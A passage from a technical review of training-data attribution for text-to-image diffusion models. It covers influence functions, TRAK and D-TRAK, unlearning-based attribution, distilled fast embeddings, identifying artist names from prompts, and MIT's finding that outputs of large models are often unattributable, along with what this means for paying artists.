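Here $\hat z$ is the output with its prompt, $z$ is a training image with its caption, and $\theta_0$ is the model's weights. The gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ is the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss fastest. The Hessian matrix $H$ describes how the training loss curves around the current weights. The score is high when a change that makes the model worse at $z$ also makes it worse at $\hat z$. The formula has two weaknesses. It extrapolates from a tiny change to complete removal, and $H$ has a row and a column for every weight, so researchers must approximate it.

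TRAK makes the calculation practical by using a random projection to compress each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers, and it usually averages the scores of several models. Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues adapted TRAK to diffusion models in *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) by attributing individual denoising steps to training images. They found that particular features form within a short stretch of the process. In one small model, for example, a horse became recognisable roughly between steps 650 and 500, counting down from 1,000.

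*Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2023) introduced D-TRAK, which changes the loss used to compute the gradients. It replaces the error $\lVert\epsilon-\Phi\rVert^2$ with $\lVert\Phi\rVert^2$, the squared size of the network's prediction, which leaves out the true noise. Zheng and colleagues had no theoretical justification for this change, but it worked much better. On two classes of CIFAR-10, they used each method to predict how the loss on generated images would vary between models trained on different random subsets of the data. The rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 25.7% for D-TRAK and 15.9% for TRAK. When they tried mixtures of the two losses, the ordinary diffusion loss alone did worst.

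Mlodozeniec and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They show that TRAK-style methods approximate $H$ more crudely than necessary, and report that using a better approximation with the proper loss outperforms earlier methods, including D-TRAK. The problem may therefore have been the approximation rather than the theory.

### Unlearning the output

Wang and colleagues replaced the straight-line approximation with a real change to the model. They made the model unlearn the generated image, as if it had been a training image, and then measured which training images the model represented worse. This takes one unlearning run per generated image. The reverse procedure, unlearning each training image in turn and checking whether the model got worse at the generated image, would take one run per training image.

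This might work because $H$ in the influence function is symmetric, so swapping the output and the training image leaves the score unchanged. This holds exactly only for very small changes, so the reversal still needed testing.

Raising the loss alone would damage other concepts, as in Kumari and colleagues' first attempt at ablation, so the team added a term that keeps the loss on the whole training set low. Leaving out a constant, they approximated the goal as minimising

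$$-\mathcal{L}(\hat z,\theta)+\frac{N}{2}(\theta-\theta_0)^{\top}F\,(\theta-\theta_0)$$

The first part rewards a higher loss on the output. The second penalises moving the weights $\theta$ away from their original values $\theta_0$, and penalises it most for the weights that matter most to the $N$ training images. The Fisher information matrix $F$ holds this measure of importance. The team kept only its diagonal, one number per weight, which they obtained by squaring that weight's gradient and averaging over the training set. Each update is then

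$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\frac{\alpha}{N}F^{-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}(\hat z,\theta)$$

The gradient moves the weights towards a higher loss on the output. Multiplying by $F^{-1}$ keeps the change small for weights that the rest of the training data depends on and makes it larger for the others. The number $\alpha$ sets the step size. As in Custom Diffusion, the team changed only the key and value matrices in cross-attention. One update was enough for the MSCOCO model.

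The score of a training image is the rise in its loss:

$$\tau(\hat z,z)=\mathcal{L}(z,\theta_{-\hat z})-\mathcal{L}(z,\theta_0)$$

where $\theta_{-\hat z}$ are the weights after unlearning. An unrelated image should score near zero. With one very small update, this reduces to the influence function with $F$ in place of $H$. The practical difference is that the team takes larger steps and measures the new loss directly.

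### The retraining test

The team tested the method on a model that Georgiev and colleagues had trained on the 118,287 images of MSCOCO, a set small enough to retrain on repeatedly. The team generated 110 pictures with this model. For each picture and each attribution method, they removed the $K$ highest-scoring training images and trained a new model from scratch, a procedure called leave-K-out retraining.

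They then measured how much the diffusion loss on the generated image had risen and how much a new image, made from the same prompt and starting noise, differed from the original. The second comparison is useful because separately trained diffusion models tend to produce similar images from the same noise. Some variation remains, so the team also retrained models without $K$ random images as a baseline.

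| Images removed by | Rise in loss, K = 500 (thousandths) | Rise in loss, K = 4,000 (thousandths) | Pixel change, K = 500 (hundredths) | Pixel change, K = 4,000 (hundredths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| CLIP | 4.2 | 6.4 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| CLIP, tuned in 2023 | 4.4 | 6.9 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| DINO | 4.8 | 8.1 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| DINO, tuned in 2023 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
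| TRAK | 5.2 | 7.1 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| D-TRAK | 5.4 | 9.6 | 5.9 | 7.8 |
| Unlearning | 5.6 | 9.8 | 5.1 | 6.1 |

Removing the 500 images chosen by unlearning (0.42% of the training set) raised the loss as much as removing about 57,500 random images, nearly half the set. The equivalent figure was 55,800 for D-TRAK and 44,300 for DINO. This is good evidence that the methods find influential training images.

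This is much weaker evidence that unlearning is the best of the methods. At $K=500$, its lead over D-TRAK was 0.2 thousandths, and each figure has a standard error of 0.16. The leads at 1,000 and 4,000 images were also within the standard errors. D-TRAK changed the pixels more at every $K$, by a clear margin at 4,000. The two methods were about equal when the team compared the pictures with CLIP. Measuring loss may also favour unlearning, which ranks images by changes in loss.

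The 2023 tuning improved the CLIP embeddings slightly but did not improve DINO's loss figures. This fits the earlier signs that the benchmark measures something narrower than general influence.

The method needed the Fisher term. Without it, removing the chosen images raised the loss by 3.5 thousandths at every $K$, no better than chance. The choice of weights mattered less: updating the whole network instead of the key and value matrices reduced the rise in loss at $K=4{,}000$ from 9.8 to 8.4 thousandths. The team also tried D-TRAK's altered loss, which works in D-TRAK but made their own method's results worse.

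The retrained models mostly lost the ability to reproduce the particular picture, rather than its whole subject. For example, a model that could no longer reproduce one bus scene could still draw other buses. In a check on 40 outputs, removing 4,000 images reduced the CLIP similarity between the old and new versions of the target picture to 0.61, compared with 0.83 for pictures with similar captions.

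Wang and colleagues also tested unlearning on the 2023 benchmark, using 20 customized models and 400 outputs. Unlearning matched the tuned embeddings on objects and clearly beat them on artists' styles, even though the embeddings had been trained for this task. It needed 100 small updates in these tests. Leaving Custom Diffusion's special word V\* out of the prompts made the results worse, though still good.

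### Less favourable results in 2026

Two later tests by researchers at Sony AI found the 2024 method far less effective. In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) ran retraining tests on CIFAR-10, the painting collection ArtBench-10 and MSCOCO. They measured how reliably removing the training images a method had identified changed a generated picture more than removing random ones did, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaged over four measures of picture similarity, the 2024 method scored between 0.51 and 0.55 on the three datasets, while DINO scored 0.58 to 0.72 and D-TRAK 0.70 to 0.75.

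Serrà and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, ran a different test from the original. They wrote their own version of the unlearning method, tuned its settings only on CIFAR-10 and used a different kind of network. They removed the top-ranked training images for 20 outputs at once, up to 40% of the data, and judged only the generated images, a measure on which unlearning had already trailed D-TRAK in 2024.

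That rival method, however, still works by unlearning the output. It trains on the original data while raising the output's loss up to a fixed limit, and it scored 0.76 to 0.90. Because the diffusion loss varies a lot with the random noise, Serrà and colleagues use the same noise to measure each image before and after unlearning. With different noise, their score on MSCOCO fell by 19%. They report that earlier unlearning methods did not keep the noise the same, which could explain part of the poor result. The reversal itself seems sound, but small changes in loss are hard to measure accurately.

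In *GUDA*, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the art style, rather than the individual training images, that most influenced a generated image. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 60 styles, then made comparison models that each left out one of 16 styles. The 2024 method identified the most influential style in 4.7% of cases, about the same as guessing among the 16. Average CLIP similarity identified it in 33.8% of cases, and their own method, which unlearns each style as a group, did so in 45.6%.

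The 2024 method scores individual training images and was not built to score groups. Wang and colleagues, who developed it, had warned that individual scores can miss interactions between images in a group. But an artist who wants credit or payment usually has many pictures in the training set and needs to know their combined influence.

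## 2025 and 2026: faster tracing, artist names and the limits of scale

The 2024 unlearning method takes 2.28 hours on an A100 graphics processor to trace one image that the MSCOCO model generates in 21.5 seconds. Image services typically charge 5 to 10 cents per picture, so none could afford to run the method on every output. In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) used the slow method's results to train an embedding to predict them.

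### Learning the slow method's rankings

The team first improved the teacher. The 2024 method gave each weight its own importance and ignored how weights act together. The new version treats each layer as a block and approximates it with two smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. In the retraining test, removing the 4,000 top-ranked images raised the loss by 0.0107 instead of 0.0098. The change in pixels rose from 0.061 to 0.075, which nearly closed the gap with D-TRAK.

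The team then generated 5,000 images from MSCOCO captions. Ranking the whole training set for each one would have taken too long, so they used DINO to find the 10,000 most similar training images and ran the teacher only on those, which gave 50 million ranks. This shortcut could miss influential images that look nothing like the output, but removing the top 500 or 1,000 images from the short list raised the loss as much as removing the top images from the full ranking. When they removed 4,000 images, the short list did somewhat worse.

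The new embedding is a small network on top of two existing ones, DINO for the picture and CLIP for the caption. It learns by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell_{\text{BCE}}\big(\pi_i,\ \sigma(\alpha r_i+\beta)\big)\right],\qquad r_i=\cos\big(f(\hat z),f(z_i)\big)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the teacher's rank for training image $z_i$ divided by the number of candidates, so it ranges from nearly 0 for the most influential image to 1 for the least. The similarity $r_i$ compares the embeddings $f$ of the output and the training image. The function $\sigma$ and the fitted numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ convert this similarity into a predicted rank, and the binary cross-entropy $\ell_{\text{BCE}}$ is lowest when the prediction equals $\pi_i$. For one training example in ten, the team drew a random image from outside the short list and gave it the worst rank, so that the embedding would also learn to rank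 unrelated images last.

After that, tracing an output is an ordinary similarity search over stored embeddings. It takes 18.7 milliseconds, about 440,000 times faster than the teacher and over 1,000 times faster than generating the image.

| Method | Time per output | Storage | Rise in loss, K = 500 (thousandths) | Rise in loss, K = 4,000 (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | – | 3.51 | 3.47 |
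| DINO | 11.6 ms | 354 MB | 4.76 | 8.06 |
| DINO and CLIP text, untuned | 18.6 ms | 578 MB | 4.88 | 8.02 |
| Distilled embedding | 18.7 ms | 354 MB | 5.28 | 9.35 |
| D-TRAK | 46.7 s | 30 GB | 5.44 | 9.59 |
| Unlearning, 2024 | 2.28 h | 438 MB | 5.57 | 9.78 |
| Unlearning, improved | 2.28 h | 1.9 GB | 5.83 | 10.70 |

Removing random images already raises the loss by 3.51 thousandths, so the methods should be compared by how much further they raise it. At $K=500$, the distilled embedding's advantage over random removal is about three quarters of the teacher's, and plain DINO's is a little over half. The gain is less clear in the generated images. Removing the 500 images chosen by the distilled embedding changed the pixels by 4.78 hundredths, compared with 4.63 hundredths for the untuned pair of embeddings, a difference within the standard error.

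The running times also leave out preparation. Ranking the short lists for the 5,000 images took 1,250 processor-hours, enough to run the slow method on about 550 outputs. A popular service would quickly make up that time, but the embedding learns the influences within one model, so a new model would need new rankings.

### Stable Diffusion and the missing retraining test

The team repeated the procedure on Stable Diffusion v1.4, using pictures and prompts from real users. For each output they retrieved 100,000 similar images from LAION-400M, and for the training outputs they ranked a random fifth of these. This took 15,150 processor-hours for about 5,000 outputs.

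They then tested how well the embedding predicted the teacher's rankings for new outputs. Tuning improved the predictions, and accuracy was still rising when the training data ran out. The test shows only that the embedding agrees with the teacher, because nobody had retrained Stable Diffusion without the top-ranked images, which would be prohibitively expensive. An accurate embedding would therefore reproduce any errors the teacher makes about Stable Diffusion. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and cite evidence that influence estimates may weaken in very large language models.

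There is some reason to doubt the rankings. Tuned image embeddings predicted the teacher's ranks better than tuned text embeddings on MSCOCO, but good predictions on Stable Diffusion required text features. Wang's doctoral thesis, *Tracing Generated Content Back to Training Data*, which has a defence scheduled for July 2026, reports that the relative importance of text and visual features "shifts drastically across different settings". For a prompt that mentioned "magical owls", both teacher and student retrieved pictures of owls, although the generated image contained none. Only retraining could establish whether captions with owls shaped the output in some less visible way or the teacher was responding more to the prompt than to the picture.

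Wang and colleagues present their work as a step towards compensating the people who supply training data, but the embedding learns only the order of the images. A payment scheme would also need the size of each image's influence, since the top-ranked image might account for half of the total or a millionth of it. The team tried to predict the teacher's scores directly, but this reached only 0.009 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the teacher's top 1,000 images, compared with 0.724 for predicting ranks.

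### Rival methods

Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), from Sony and the University of Illinois, built on the same idea in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*. They use a different teacher, TID, which estimates how much removing a training image would shift the model's noise predictions around the output. Their student, TIDE, computes its embeddings from the diffusion model's internal activity and learns from new teacher scores in every training batch instead of a fixed set prepared in advance.

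They tested both with the Sony retraining test, in which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. TIDE scored 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.85 on ArtBench-10, far above DINO's 0.63 and 0.57. On MSCOCO, the only one of the three datasets with captions, TID scored 0.78, TIDE 0.75 and DINO 0.73, and the difference between TIDE and DINO was within the standard errors. The large advantage over plain similarity search has therefore not yet appeared on text-to-image models, and the ones tested were small and made images 64 pixels wide. The main comparison also leaves out the Adobe team's distilled embedding, so it does not show which of the two fast methods is better.

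Some of the experiments suggest how to improve the Adobe team's teacher. TID's score on CIFAR-10 fell by 9.3% when Liu and colleagues based it on the ordinary diffusion loss, and by 9.2% when they used different random noise for the output and the training images. The Adobe team's teacher relies on changes in that loss, and Serrà and colleagues had already criticised earlier unlearning methods for measuring the loss with inconsistent noise.

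All of these methods need access to the model, which outsiders lack when a company keeps its weights private. In *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025) compare small patches of the output with patches of every training image, at several noise levels and two resolutions. They weight these comparisons using a formula for how an ideal diffusion model would combine its training patches. They report that the method nearly matches gradient-based methods. But it still needs the training images, which companies may also keep private, and it would give the same answer for any two models trained on the same data.

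### Which artist did the prompt name?

Some art-sharing platforms prohibit pictures made by naming an artist in the prompt, but a moderator usually sees only the picture. In *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images*, Su, Shechtman and colleagues (2025) tested whether software can recover the name from the picture. Grace Su began the work as an Adobe intern, and the other co-authors were Wang, Zhu, Hertzmann and Zhang.

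In a random sample of 10,000 prompts from Midjourney, a commercial image generator, 14.7% named one artist and 10.8% named several. For the benchmark, the team chose 110 artists whom Stable Diffusion users often name and collected 1.95 million generated images. They put different artists' names into the same prompts so that a picture's subject would not reveal the artist.

The benchmark tests four kinds of generalization:

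- from 100 artists in the training data to 10 new ones
- from short prompts ("A picture of … in the style of …") to long ones written by real users
- from one image generator to another, among SDXL, Stable Diffusion 1.5, PixArt-Σ and Midjourney
- from one artist's name in the prompt to two or three

The table shows the percentage of SDXL images for which each method identified the right artist. The embedding methods find the closest match in a collection of labelled generated images. CSD is an embedding trained on about 500,000 real artworks to recognise style. The prototypical network learns to place a generated image near the average embedding of the artist's real works, so it can identify a new artist if it is given some of their works. The ordinary classifier can only identify artists it was trained on.

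| Method | Known artists, short prompts | Known artists, long prompts | New artists, short prompts | New artists, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| DINOv2 | 28.7 | 14.1 | 37.2 | 16.4 |
| DINO, tuned in 2023 | 45.1 | 21.7 | 55.8 | 30.7 |
| CLIP, tuned in 2023 | 48.1 | 20.3 | 60.0 | 30.2 |
| CLIP | 53.4 | 22.8 | 78.5 | 35.3 |
| CSD | 66.4 | 30.1 | 84.6 | 44.4 |
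| Prototypical network | 74.9 | 40.3 | 75.5 | 57.7 |
| Ordinary classifier | 76.4 | 40.7 | – | – |

The embeddings that the Adobe team had tuned for attribution in 2023 did worse than plain CLIP, though the plain CLIP model was also larger. Long prompts were much harder for every method because the rest of the prompt dilutes the artist's style. The best accuracy on long prompts, about 41% for known artists, is impressive with 100 possible names but far too low for removing pictures automatically.

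Changing the generator was a bigger problem. On PixArt-Σ, the ordinary classifier scored 41.9% with short prompts and 12.9% with long ones. Adding training images from other generators did not improve results on a generator missing from the training set. Real paintings were also poor training data. A prototypical network trained only on them identified 16.5% of known artists, compared with 43.9% when trained on generated images. The images a model produces for an artist's name evidently differ in style from the artist's own work.

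Prompts with several names were harder still. The prototypical network's score for ranking the correct names near the top was 77.6 out of 100 for short prompts with two names, but 35.3 for long prompts with three.

The benchmark may also be less useful for newer models. Su and colleagues left out Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX because an artist's name often had little or no effect on the images these models produced. They suggest that the developers may have filtered the training data. For artists, this resembles a successful concept ablation and has a similar limitation, because a user may still be able to get the style by describing it. The team did not test such descriptions, or models customized on an artist's work.

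### Attribution decay

In August 2026, two MIT researchers challenged the idea that an output has particular training images behind it at all. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, measured how much a generated image changes when the model has never seen one "unit" of its training data. A unit can be a single image, all the pictures of one person or all the works of one artist. For an output $y$, they define the counterfactual radius as

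$$\text{CR}(y)=\max_i\, d(y,\,y'_i)$$

where $y'_i$ is the picture that the model makes without unit $i$, from the same prompt and starting noise, and $d$ is the distance between two pictures. If even the largest change is small, no single unit was responsible for the output.

Computing this by retraining would take one new model per unit. Dai and Gifford instead built each model as an ensemble of smaller diffusion models, trained separately on different parts of the data, and averaged their predictions. To remove a unit, they switch off every component that trained on it. A unique binary code determines which components train on each unit, and all codes contain the same number of ones. For any two units, each therefore has at least one component that trained on it and not on the other, so removing one never removes all trace of the other. The number of components needed grows very slowly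 with the number of units. Twenty components provide 184,756 codes with ten ones each.

They trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public datasets. The average radius shrank roughly as a power law of training set size. The fit was good for pixel distance ($R^2=0.85$) and weaker for distance in a CLIP-style embedding ($R^2=0.59$). In one example, removing the painter Robert Campin's works from a model trained on 1,336 artworks clearly changed the picture it produced. With 50,000 artworks, removing the painter whose work most resembled the output left the picture largely unchanged.

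The decline also appeared in models that follow text prompts, and when the team removed a fixed 1/96 of the data instead of a single image. Similarity search also became less reliable. With larger training sets, the training image most similar to an output more often remained the most similar even after the model had lost all access to it, so that image could not have caused the resemblance.

This is strong evidence for the trend but weaker evidence of its size in commercial models. The researchers checked the method against ordinary retraining with 1,282 separate models, but only on sets of 256 and 1,024 handwritten digits. Only two of the 24 ensembles treated artists as units. Some commercial models train on a billion or more images, thousands of times more than the largest ensemble. The decline is also an average. Large models occasionally reproduce a training picture almost exactly, and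 those outputs remain attributable.

Dai and Gifford suspect that redundancy is the cause. If many training pictures teach the model the same thing, it can produce the same output without any one of them. Removing duplicates from the training data might make outputs easier to attribute.

### Single images, groups and payment

The MIT result is compatible with the Adobe team's retraining tests, which removed between 500 and 4,000 chosen images at once. Dai and Gifford state that their findings still allow for attribution to groups. Both teams define influence by what happens when training data is missing, and Wang's thesis abstract, written before the MIT paper came out, describes the goal as finding a subset whose removal would prevent the output. The disagreement is about what an individual score means. The unlearning method scores each image separately, but if removing that image alone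 would change nothing, a high score probably means it belongs to a group of images that together affect the output.

Such groups can be very large. Serrà and colleagues retrained models without a random 40% of the training data and got strikingly similar pictures from the same starting noise. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, removing the images that TID had chosen for 20 outputs visibly changed the pictures, but those images made up 29% to 32% of the training data, a share few artists could supply.

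Suppose a thousand painters each contribute similar sunsets. Removing any one painter's work changes nothing, so a scheme that pays for the effect of removal pays nobody, although the model could not paint sunsets without them. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, would share the credit among them by averaging each contributor's effect over many possible subsets of the data, including small ones where each painter still matters. However, estimating it directly requires many retrained models. A company could also pay the group and divide the money in proportion to the number of pictures each painter supplied, without using attribution for that division.

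Gifford draws a different conclusion in *When AI art has no author* (2026), MIT's article about the study. Gifford argues that if outputs have nothing to do with any individual piece of training data, this raises questions about fair use and how authors get paid. The paper suggests that a developer could generate pictures until one has a small enough radius, then use the result to dispute that a protected work was the source. But redundancy weakens that defence, because other copies may supply the same content, as Bogen and colleagues noted about retraining. In Gifford's article, the law professor James Grimmelmann expects that courts will need other ways to assess copying. Liu and colleagues likewise warn that attribution scores alone do not establish copying or a right to compensation.

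A prompt that names an artist avoids part of this problem because it shows whose style the user asked for, even if that artist's pictures barely changed the model. The company running the generator already has the prompt, so it could pay named artists without tracing any training images. However, about three quarters of the Midjourney prompts in the sample did not name an artist.
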